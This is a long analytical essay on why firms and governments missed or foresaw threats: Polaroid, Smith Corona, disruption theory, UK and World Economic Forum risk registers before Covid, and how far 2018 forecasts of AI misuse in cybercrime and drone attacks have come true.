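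Baum and Lant (2003), in *Hits and Misses*, came closer to measuring mistakes. They modelled how managers of Manhattan hotels sorted other hotels into competitors and non-competitors, then compared the managers' criteria with what actually affected competition. Managers looked for competitors among hotels similar to their own in location, price and size, and gave too much weight to location. They mistook some non-competitors for competitors and overlooked some actual competitors.

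Watching similar hotels is still sensible. FORRT's *Localized Competition and Organizational Failure in the Manhattan Hotel Industry, 1898*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Kalnins (2016) confirmed an older finding using hotels across the United States. Hotels failed sooner when they faced more competition from others close to them in size, location and price. But these studies compared hotels only with other hotels, and a manager who correctly identified all those competitors could still have missed that business travellers had begun to meet by video.

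### Rivals that look alike and rivals that meet the same need

Bergen and Peteraf (2002), in *Competitor identification and competitor analysis*, warn managers against watching only the companies that sell the same product. Their analysis also covers potential competitors, which have the resources to enter the market but haven't done so, and substitutors, which meet the same need in another way. For a business hotel, the hotel across the street is a direct competitor, the owner of a nearby block of furnished flats is a potential competitor, and a video-calling service is a substitutor because it can remove the reason for the trip.

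It can be hard to tell which need a product meets. In Wharton@Work's *Fending Off Your Deadliest Threats* (2014), the management professor Nicolaj Siggelkow says that electric drills compete with neckties because many people buy drills as presents for husbands and fathers. This is a teaching example, and Siggelkow credits Black and Decker with having worked it out, so it is not evidence that drill makers missed anything.

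Economists have a test for substitutes that doesn't depend on resemblance. Cattani, Porac and Thomas (2017), in *Categories and Competition*, trace it to a 1940 proposal to measure how the price of one company's product affects demand for another's:

Cross-elasticity of demand = % change in demand for B / % change in the price of A

If hotels raised their prices by 10% and people made 5% more video calls as a result, the cross-elasticity would be 0.5. A positive number means customers treat the two as substitutes, and a number near zero means they don't.

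The result depends heavily on when someone measures it. In a 1953 American competition case, the chemical company DuPont had 75% of cellophane sales but a much smaller share of the market for all flexible packaging. The court accepted the wider market because customers would have switched to other materials if DuPont had raised its price further. Critics attacked the decision. One problem is that when any company already charges as much as it can, its customers are ready to leave.

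More seriously for anyone looking for future threats, the test detects only products that are already good and cheap enough to switch to. In 1980, a 10% rise in typewriter prices would probably have led very few buyers to switch to computers, so the test would have missed the product that later ended the typewriter business. Figures on how readily employers replace staff with today's AI have the same limitation.

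### Polaroid saw digital photography coming

Polaroid sold instant cameras at or below cost and made its money on film. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied Polaroid's response to digital imaging to find out how managers' beliefs affect what a company learns to do.

Polaroid started work on digital imaging early. Davies's lecture slides, *Polaroid* (2009), which draw on their study, date its digital imaging group to 1981 and its microelectronics laboratory to 1986. By 1989, more than 40% of its research spending went on digital imaging. In Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*, Gavetti recounts that Polaroid's engineers first tried to build a digital camera that printed its own pictures, but the technology wasn't ready. They then worked on one without a printer, and by 1993 had a working megapixel prototype for consumers, arguably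 the first in the world.

Polaroid's senior managers believed that "all the money is in the software", meaning film, which digital cameras don't use. They overruled the engineers and moved them to a digital X-ray machine, which flopped. Polaroid didn't release a digital camera until 1996, priced at $3,000 to $5,000. By 1997, digital imaging had lost $120–130 million, and established products still brought in more than 90% of revenue. The company declared bankruptcy in 2001.

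Polaroid had therefore recognised the threat about 20 years before it failed. Gavetti blames managers for refusing to change their beliefs, and their belief about film does seem to have delayed the camera. It is less clear that an earlier camera would have saved the company, because the managers were partly right about which products made money. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh found that Polaroid's competitor Fujifilm barely covered its operating costs on cameras and survived by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to make products such as coatings and cosmetics.

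Kodak did not ignore digital photography, although it is the usual example of a company that did. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, examined the half-century of decisions before Kodak's bankruptcy and found little sign of the inertia for which the company became famous. Kodak had invested heavily in research, sold several digital products and bought companies with promising imaging technology.

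### Smith Corona and the personal computer

Digital cameras were still cameras, so Polaroid's managers could easily notice them. The American typewriter maker Smith Corona faced a substitute that was a different kind of product. People bought personal computers for many purposes, and a computer with a printer also made a typewriter unnecessary. For *Trying to Become a Different Type of Company*, Danneels (2010) interviewed 17 of Smith Corona's former executives and directors and read thousands of pages of press reports and company filings.

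In 1980, Smith Corona had about half of the American typewriter market. It was six years into a legal battle with Japanese typewriter makers, chiefly Brother, which it accused of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. The dispute lasted two decades and became the longest trade litigation in American history. Smith Corona seems to be a clear example of a company that focused on similar competitors while a rival from outside its industry took its customers.

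The records show that Smith Corona saw computers as competition and tried to respond. It introduced word processors with screens in 1985 and made them more and more like computers. It advertised them as able to do the job people thought they needed a computer for, at a fraction of the price. In 1990, it formed an alliance with the Taiwanese manufacturer Acer to sell computers under the Smith Corona name. Reviewers liked them, but customers thought of Smith Corona as a typewriter company, and it stopped selling them after nine months. It then put its name on other companies' fax machines, telephones and even office chairs. In 1995, products outside typewriters, word processors and their supplies still made up only 6% of sales.

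Danneels nevertheless found that Smith Corona's managers "dismissed PC as a substitute product". The company had advertised against computers, so they probably knew about them but underestimated how many typewriter buyers would switch. They also had a precedent, since competitors' electronic calculators had driven the company's mechanical ones off the market around 1970.

The company's accounts gave little warning.

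| Year | Sales ($ million) | Operating profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 176.3 | −47.4 |
| 1987 | 259.0 | 42.4 |
| 1989 | 401.8 | 51.1 |
| 1991 | 302.3 | 29.1 |
| 1993 | 232.3 | −15.1 |
| 1995 | 196.3 | −47.7 |
| 1997 | 77.3 | −0.8 |

Sales more than doubled between 1985 and 1989, while personal computers were spreading. The company stayed profitable for three years after sales began to fall, and it kept about 45% of the market for consumer electronic typewriters in the early to mid-1990s. A manager who judged the company by that share would have thought it was a secure leader, because market share compares a company only with others selling the same kind of product.

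An earlier warning might not have helped much. Smith Corona earned gross margins of 50–70% on ribbons, and a former vice president recalled a reluctance to give up the supplies business. Danneels argues that managers relied too much on the brand and never considered using their manufacturing skills for other products. But a former chief operating officer, asked what product the company should have developed next, said, "I still don't know what that idea would have been".

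Each company knew about the newcomer to its market. Polaroid's engineers understood it, but their superiors overruled them. Smith Corona underestimated it, then responded late and badly. In Watkins and Bazerman's terms, these were mostly failures of prioritisation and mobilisation.

### Does disruption theory explain these failures?

The best-known explanation for such failures comes from *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), by the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen. He argued that good management can ruin a company. Managers listen to their best customers and keep improving the product until it does more than most people need. A newcomer then offers a worse but cheaper or more convenient product to customers the incumbent doesn't much want. The incumbent could respond but has little reason to, because that market looks small and unprofitable. The newcomer improves and eventually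 takes the incumbent's main customers as well.

King and Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's disruption theory on 77 examples from two of his books. According to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*, they surveyed 79 experts on whether each case had the four elements the theory requires.

| Element | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 | 69% |
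| The improvements outpaced customers' needs | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

If the four elements were independent, about 6% of the cases (0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62), or four or five, would have all of them by chance. The experts found seven, so there is little sign that the elements belong together as the theory says. When experts on the same case disagreed about whether an element was present, the researchers counted it as present, which favoured Christensen's theory.

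The 9% is still a harsh summary, because it comes largely from the second element, which at most 17 cases could satisfy. A manager who wants to know whether newcomers are dangerous doesn't need that element. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) also interprets the counts more cautiously than King and Baatartogtokh do.

In 30 of the 77 cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded at all. Christensen and his co-author thought national postal services could have protected themselves by offering email, but postal executives had little control over prices or working practices and lacked the necessary skills. Sawmill companies had no particular ability to make plastics. Better foresight might have helped these organisations shrink in an orderly way, but it would not have let them win. A company's collapse is therefore poor evidence that its managers failed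 to see the threat.

King and Baatartogtokh did find established companies that missed rivals. Upmarket bookshops at first did not take the chains in shopping malls seriously, and makers of customer-management software overlooked Salesforce. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed a competitor's boxed beef because it was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed. In each case, the newcomer sold much the same thing as the incumbent, so managers can evidently overlook familiar kinds of rivals as well as unfamiliar ones.

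Christensen's forecasts show that a theory about what companies overlook can lead people who use it to overlook other things. In 2007, he predicted that the iPhone would not succeed. His theory directs attention to cheap, simple products for undemanding customers, but the iPhone was expensive and did more than other phones. King and Baatartogtokh suggest that he may not have allowed for how quickly people's needs would grow. Christensen had also expected ultrasound to displace X-ray imaging and 1.8-inch disk drives to displace larger ones, but neither happened.

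The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory's evidence in *The New Yorker* in 2014. In a passage reproduced by the education blog e-Literate, she calls *The Innovator's Dilemma* "a set of handpicked case studies" and argues that a model's predictions are only as good as the historical evidence and methods behind them. Christensen defended his work by arguing that statistical tests use measures too blunt to detect disruption, and that detailed case histories support the theory. To answer that defence, King and Baatartogtokh designed their survey to go through his cases one by one. They still think the theory is useful as a warning against short-sightedness, but not as a prediction of what most companies will do.

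### The companies nobody writes about

Handpicked cases cannot show how often substitutes defeat established companies. Suppose substitutes threaten 1,000 companies and 200 of them collapse. If authors write about half of the collapses and one in 40 of the survivals, readers will find 100 stories of collapse and 20 of survival. They will conclude that 83% of threatened companies collapse, when the true figure is 20%.

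Danneels chose to study Smith Corona partly because it had failed, reasoning that failures are often more informative than successes. Choosing a failed company is a reasonable way to learn how companies fail, but it can't show how common failure is.

Christensen and his co-author chose all 77 cases as examples of disruption, so the sample probably contains more failures than a random selection would. Even so, the incumbents in 29 of the cases didn't flounder. Some coexisted with the newcomer, and some benefited from it. Disney responded to computer animation by working with the studio Pixar and later buying it. In another case, which Christensen taught, a start-up designed a camera as thin as a credit card and hoped that the large manufacturers would ignore it. One of them noticed, brought out a better product and drove the start-up from the market. Few people have heard of that camera, and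 successful defences are usually just as little known.

The selection problem also affects explanations of why companies failed. With hindsight, writers can usually find a warning that a bankrupt company's managers ignored, but few look for warnings that surviving companies ignored.

### What carries over to AI risk?

In the best-documented cases, the companies already knew about the threat, and this is the finding most relevant to AI. Polaroid's senior managers overruled its engineers because of an old belief about profits, and the engineers needed a way to stop that, not a longer list of dangers. AI developers are in a similar position when they publish research on displacement but have no rule that requires them to act on it.

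AI developers have different incentives from the incumbents, though. Polaroid's managers had good reason to worry about their own company, but an AI developer sells the substitute, so the displacement it considers would mainly harm other people. It is more like Acer than Smith Corona, and typewriter makers could not have relied on Acer to warn them about computers. Governments and trade unions are more like the incumbents, because they stand to lose revenue or members.

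A company can also measure its failure by its sales. Smith Corona's sales figures showed the problem late, but after 1989 they were clearly falling. Society has no comparable measure of people's influence over their institutions. National income could rise while that influence fell, as in the invented country whose AI profits doubled its income. The closest equivalents to sales are probably wages as a share of national income and of tax revenue. These would measure only the economic part of the loss, and Smith Corona's record growth in the late 1980s suggests that such figures can look healthy until quite late.

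MIT Sloan Management Review's *Early Warning of New Rivals* recommends that managers look for threats by planning how they would enter their own market as a newcomer. It argues that newcomers usually sell related products, belong to the same supply chain or have the right skills, and that those with only the skills are the hardest to anticipate. American steelmakers, for example, lost the market for drinks cans to aluminium and plastics companies.

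This exercise would work for part of the AI problem. AI companies want some of the money that employers spend on wages, so a union could ask which of its members' tasks those companies would try to automate first. But citizens could lose political influence without anybody wanting to take it, so an analyst who looked for a newcomer planning to do so would not find one.

Business writers can also be relaxed about defeat. King and Baatartogtokh advise managers to decide whether a market is still worth fighting for, and to plan an orderly retreat if it isn't. Smith Corona shrank from more than 4,000 employees in 1980 to 43 near the end, which was hard on the town where most of them had worked. But its customers got a better tool, and its former employees could look for work at companies that still needed people. If AI took over most of the roles that give people influence, people would have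 no other industry to move to.

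## Did national and global risk registers name the disasters that came?

Some governments publish their risk registers, so their expectations are easier to check than those of Smith Corona's managers, which researchers have to learn from interviews and company records. Britain has published its register since 2008, and a public inquiry with the power to demand documents has examined how officials assessed the danger of a pandemic before Covid-19. The World Economic Forum has published a global equivalent every year since 2006.

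### How officials turn a danger into a score

British officials score each danger from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, using the scale set out in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

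Likelihood is the chance that an event happens within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic costs and disruption to essential services, and the most severe consequences carry the most weight in the score.

A flood might fill a few cellars or submerge part of a city, so officials can't give floods in general a single score. They instead score one version of each danger, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Planners then prepare for that version, so the choice of scenario affects the plan as well as the scores.

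When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. Their reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. On the 2026 scale, a 14% chance would score 4 for likelihood and 750,000 deaths would score 5 for impact, the same scores the government now gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen.

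### The disease Britain prepared for

The briefing to Hancock appears in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which is chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett. She found that British risk assessments had consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until just before Covid. Officials also had a second scenario, for a new infectious disease other than influenza. The table shows how many deaths they assumed in each.

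| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom, about a thousand times as many as officials had estimated in 2019 for a new disease. They had based that estimate on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, which never became a pandemic. Their expert advisers had called another such outbreak likely but warned that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely, and the health department still based its scenario on SARS alone.

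The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because they rest on opposite assumptions about the response. The estimate of 820,000 deaths from influenza left out any measures the government might take, because officials thought their effect too hard to predict. For the 2019 estimate of 200 deaths from a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak.

A new disease as deadly as the officials' influenza scenario but only a tenth as likely, at 0.3% a year, would kill roughly 2,250 people a year on average (0.003 × 750,000). The single new-disease outbreak they listed would kill 200 a year even if it happened every year. Their rules did not require them to leave out the deadlier scenario, since in 2014 and 2016 they excluded only scenarios with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years.

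Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, had the same gap. It assumed that half the population would fall ill with influenza and that 2.5% of them would die, or up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Its aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. Covid could spread as widely as influenza, but fighting it required contact tracing, quarantine and border screening, which officials had associated with small outbreaks. Nobody had prepared to do any of these nationally, and the government virtually abandoned the strategy as soon as Covid arrived.

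Between 2008 and 2019, the official assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS, so a careful reader might have assumed that one existed. Hallett's team asked for the plan but never received it, and she was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

### Right category, wrong scenario?

Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She argues that an outbreak on a pandemic scale was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases. She disagrees with several witnesses who had described Covid as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it.

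The officials who compiled the register can still claim considerable success. They put a pandemic at the top of their list for 15 years, gave it a sensible likelihood, and warned of mass illness and overwhelmed hospitals. They named the disaster that came if the category is "pandemic", but not if it is "pandemic influenza". How well any old warning did depends on how broad a category the auditor chooses, but the narrower one mattered for planning because planners had prepared for influenza, not for pandemics in general.

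Hancock told the inquiry that the choice of disease was the smaller mistake. He blamed a "flawed doctrine" under which officials planned to manage the effects of a pandemic instead of trying to stop it. He had an obvious interest in criticising a strategy he had inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months when Covid arrived. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed but said the country also needed a practical plan for when everything else failed.

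If Hancock is right, naming the correct disease would not have been enough. Officials could have replaced "influenza" with "coronavirus" and still planned mainly for the sick and the dead. Germany came close to testing this. In January 2013, its government gave parliament an analysis of a pandemic in which an invented coronavirus, Modi-SARS, killed at least 7.5 million people over three years. That was about as close as a register could come to naming the danger, yet German hospitals and surgeries still ran short of masks in spring 2020. Germany had far fewer deaths per head than Britain in the first wave, but it also had more intensive care beds and laboratories, so we can't credit much of the difference to the analysis.

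### Harm from the response

The closest thing to a missing category in the British assessments was the damage done by fighting the disease. Officials had estimated how many people a virus might kill, but not what would happen if the government closed schools and businesses to stop it. In April 2022, a government board on pandemics partly attributed to lockdown a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020, the largest on record. The board called the lack of any full assessment of such measures "a significant gap".

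Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had raised the underlying problem in July 2019, when he wrote to tell Katharine Hammond that the method behind the assessments did not capture how one risk can contribute to another. Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that compiled the assessments. She agreed to look into it, but Covid arrived about six months later.

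This omission resembles displacement harm more than the mistake about influenza does. Studying the virus alone could not have revealed the harm from closing schools, because that harm came from how people reacted to the virus. To foresee the harm from lockdown, officials would have had to ask what a frightened government would do. Tests of AI models are similarly limited because they don't show how people will react to the models.

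The registers of the UK's devolved governments failed in other ways. Scottish officials mostly took the UK assessment and substituted Scottish population figures. The Welsh government had named pandemic influenza in its corporate risk register in 2014, but by 2019 the register covered every kind of civil emergency with the phrase "disruption event", which was too vague to plan from. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018–19 register that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about this, and told the inquiry that it lacked the resources.

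### What reviewers recommended

No outside body had reviewed the national assessment until January 2021, when the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so. According to Hallett, the engineers recommended a range of scenarios for each risk and a study of how risks connect. They also thought priorities should not be based mainly on likelihood, because officials often can't estimate it with confidence. They wanted decisions to depend more on how bad an event would be and how well the country could deal with it.

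Hallett agreed and included most of these ideas in her recommendation on risk assessment. She also asked governments to consider how to prevent an emergency, to assess long-term risks alongside short-term ones, and to examine how each risk would affect vulnerable people.

Hammond had told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, and that her team "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. Her objection is partly right, because three scenarios for each of the 2026 register's 95 entries would mean 285 to write, score and update. But planners don't need a separate plan for every scenario. Vallance and Whitty both recommended building capabilities that would help in many of them. A large contact-tracing system, for example, would be useful against several diseases.

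Hallett asks for likelihood to be given less weight, though not ignored. This would matter a great deal for AI, because there is no agreed probability for gradual disempowerment, and officials who rank dangers by likelihood must either guess or leave the danger out. The drawback is that people can imagine far more catastrophes than a government can prepare for, and likelihood is one of the few ways to choose among them.

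The government has adopted some of this advice. It now plans for "disease X", a pandemic caused by any unknown pathogen, and rates its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact as catastrophic. It has a separate entry for smaller outbreaks of diseases such as Ebola. It also says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. The UK Health Security Agency has published its first comparison of different health threats, the *Health Security Risk Assessment*, and still considers respiratory infections with pandemic potential the greatest of them. However, the national method still centres on the reasonable worst case, and the disease X scenario again assumes that half the population falls ill.

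### Have the World Economic Forum's rankings done better?

The Forum surveys experts instead of scoring a detailed scenario for each danger. For *The Global Risks Report 2026*, it asked more than 1,300 experts about risks in 2026, over the next two years and over the next ten, so the results show what worries them.

The most systematic audit, *Multi-decadal analysis of major global risk assessments reveals consistent biases*, covers the Forum's reports from 2006 to 2024. The researchers analysed the text, compared the likelihoods in the reports with the shocks that occurred, and found "consistent misalignment across most risk categories". They also found that the written reports emphasised economic matters more than the survey answers did, and environmental and social matters less. So the Forum's writers may have shifted attention away from some dangers that the experts had named.

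Risk registers have sometimes named the right disaster. In January 2008, the World Economic Forum ranked a collapse in asset prices first for both likelihood and impact, eight months before Lehman Brothers failed. The warning was specific and correct, but it came late, since American mortgage lenders had been going bankrupt throughout 2007. In January 2020, by contrast, the Forum ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact and left them out of its top ten for likelihood, when Covid was already spreading in Wuhan.

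In 2023, the experts ranked the cost of living as the top risk for the next two years, after prices had already risen sharply the year before. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that economic risks then dropped out of the two-year top ten for two years. The experts seem to have ranked the cost of living highly because they were living through it, much as people on flood plains judge future floods by recent ones. However, three editions are too few to establish a pattern, and these three are among the most striking.

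An article on the World Economic Forum's website discusses the complaint that nobody at Davos in 2014 had predicted the rise of Islamic State, the Ebola epidemic, the crisis in Ukraine or the protests in Hong Kong. The Forum replied that it does not make predictions, but that its work had featured all of these subjects. However, a meeting with nearly 300 sessions was likely to cover them, and discussing a subject is not a warning unless somebody says what might happen.

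British scores are easier to check than the Forum's rankings because they include probabilities. Suppose officials give 20 separate risks a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. If they are right, between one and five of the 20 should happen on average. If 12 happened, the officials would clearly have set the likelihoods too low. The outcome of a single risk is much weaker evidence, because a 14% estimate can be right whether or not the event happens.

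Even a perfect result on this test would show only that officials had scored the listed dangers well. To find omissions, an auditor would have to collect disasters from an independent source and check whether earlier registers had listed each one. The source would need to include slow harms, or the audit would miss them, as the register does.

Compilers of risk registers often check other lists for risks they have missed. For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations reviewed more than 40 risk reports, found over 100 risks and chose 28 for its survey. It also consulted outside institutions and ran red-team exercises, in which people try to find weaknesses in a plan. Checking other lists is an easy way to avoid an obvious omission, but reports whose writers read one another's work may all omit the same risk.

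### A separate list for slow dangers

The five-year window makes it hard to score a slow danger. Suppose a process now under way will certainly cause a crisis in 20 years. For the first 15 years, the chance of the crisis happening within five years is practically zero, so the danger scores 1 for likelihood, and then the score jumps to 5. Planners would then have at most five years to respond, and the cheapest remedies might no longer work.

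The British government keeps two lists of risks. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that require an emergency response. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers chronic risks, which are long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, security or way of life. It lists 26 of them, from climate change to plant pests.

For the chronic list, officials reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They did not score likelihood and impact, because they thought such scores worked less well for risks that are continuous and affect whole systems. This avoids the problem with the five-year window, but it also means the government has not ranked the 26 risks. A minister could not tell from the analysis whether AI or plant pests should get the money for a new programme.

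The entry on AI covers several economic harms that the companies' frameworks leave out. Officials write that automating intellectual work could disrupt many industries and reduce income tax revenue because fewer people would have jobs. They call it crucial to monitor AI's effect on employment. They also note that global technology companies own most of the leading AI tools, which concentrates power in those companies. In the entry on global technology companies, they add that these companies may influence governments and regulations.

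Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about the state with falling tax revenue from wages and the growing leverage of AI companies. The British analysis includes both, but in separate entries, and its AI entry doesn't discuss whether a government that depended less on workers' taxes would still serve workers. Officials treated the lost revenue as a budget problem and were unsure how much would be lost, since AI might help people with their work more often than replace them.

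The remedies in the AI entry address only some of the risks it describes. Officials give three examples: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models; a health service laboratory for AI; and a laboratory for AI security research. None deals with employment or tax revenue. In the officials' diagram of AI's connections to other risks, the only acute risks are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These are only examples, and other departments work on jobs. But the analysis shows that officials can recognise the harm of job displacement and still describe preparations mainly for attacks.

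### Where AI appears in the 2026 register

The government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July with seven new risks, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, cyberattacks on water systems and data centres, and a widespread failure of digital services, according to Defence Online (2026). At least two followed real events. Officials based the digital failure on the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, and added the attack on water systems after reports of similar attacks.

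A risk with a moderate impact score can still involve a lot of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists the attack on data centres with a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. By number of deaths alone, the new-disease scenario of 2019 would also have counted as moderate.

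The government's guide to the register gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, one that can make other risks worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could affect it. This rule is sensible and might have helped with pandemics, since poor public health made Covid deadlier. But it also means that officials consider AI mainly in connection with events already on the list. That makes it easy to include a cyberattack made worse by AI, but harder to include a gradual loss of political influence, which isn't tied to any acute event.

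Loss of control doesn't fit easily either. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include it. He replied that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which covers loss of control as well as risks to the economy and society (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The British government has therefore divided the dangers differently from developers, who track aspects of loss of control but not job displacement. The government's public analysis of chronic risks covers job losses and falling tax revenue.

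Some British politicians want to give AI more prominence. Eight days before the register came out, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade (The National, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns*, 2026). By the end of July, more than 125 lawmakers supported a campaign to have the government formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat (Ahmed, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). In November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack the week before on the work and pensions ministry (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

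The main register could reasonably leave out loss of control, because its readers include local emergency planners, who can stock generators for a power cut but can do little to keep an AI system under control. Moving a danger to a specialist list does no harm if the specialists have money and authority. But ministers see the main chart, and they may pay less attention to a danger listed elsewhere.

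The experts in the Forum's 2026 survey also expect serious harm from AI to come later. A digest by Atelier Horizons reports that they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over two years but fifth over ten, behind three environmental risks and misinformation. That label covers everything from job losses to an AI takeover, so the ranking doesn't show which harms the experts had in mind. A government could respond by preparing only for AI-assisted cyberattacks, as Britain prepared for pandemics by planning for influenza. The Forum could find out which harms the experts expect by splitting the label into several risks, although support theory suggests that the experts would then judge harm from AI more likely overall.

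## How well did earlier forecasts of AI harm match what happened?

Other warnings about AI are more precise than the Forum's survey, and several are now old enough to compare with what happened. The best known are a 2018 report on how people might misuse AI, OpenAI's reasons for withholding its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and predictions that AI-made fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections.

A warning can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so scoring the kind of harm, the mechanism, the scale and the timing separately is fairer. Suppose someone had warned in 2020 that burglars would use drones to break into 10,000 homes by 2025. If burglars robbed 50 homes in 2027, using drones only to check that the owners were out, the forecaster would have been right about the kind of harm, half right about the mechanism, and wrong about the scale and timing. The kind of harm is usually the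 easiest to get right, because criminals and propagandists try out most new technologies.

### Software flaws and the people who exploit them

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, summarised a 2017 Oxford workshop and the research that followed it. They considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and cases in which someone deliberately used AI, or subverted an AI system, to harm other people's security. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, and some new ones possible.

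They predicted, among other things, that AI would help people find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and write code to exploit them more quickly. In one fictional scenario, large companies and some governments first use the new methods to secure their own systems. A year or two later, criminal gangs use them in ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to recover their data.

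The part of the forecast about discovery has come true. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives counts of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

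Attacks have also grown, but much less than in the WannaLaugh scenario. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's vulnerabilities, or about 1.4%, and that this share had stayed stable. Because the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, that still means roughly twice as many exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a much narrower count by Google's researchers, who found 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 210, two-thirds more than the year before.

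Attackers have also become faster. According to Cornelißen, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers suspect that attackers find it easier to use AI to turn published flaws into attacks than to discover new ones. In one case that Greig describes, security researchers used an AI agent to find a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. The search was meant to help defenders, but one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups joined within a week.

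None of these counts measures damage. Wilson (2026) points out in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* that some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. Many of the new discoveries may also be minor. Over 90% of the reports that the open-source project curl received in recent years concerned flaws below high severity. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping people find vulnerabilities more than it was helping them attack. That matches the order in the 2018 scenario, in which defenders benefit first.

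The timing is harder to judge. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it may have prevented that. The announcement came about three years after the end of the five-year period that Brundage and colleagues considered. But the University of Cambridge (2018) publicised their work as a forecast of rapid growth in cybercrime "during the next decade", and the exploit appeared within that decade.

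Attackers may also have used AI before the first known case. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. They add that investigators often can't tell whether an attack involved AI, human labour or simple automation, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the 62% were right.

### Drones, robots and fake colleagues

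The predictions about physical attacks have been less accurate. In another scenario, terrorists plant a bomb in a cleaning robot, which joins the robots at a government ministry, recognises the finance minister's face and explodes. No comparable attack is publicly known. In August 2018, six months after the report came out, attackers flew drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president during a parade. But people piloted those drones, so the attack matched the kind of harm predicted but not the role predicted for AI. Brundage and colleagues had written that the danger from drones existed independently of AI.

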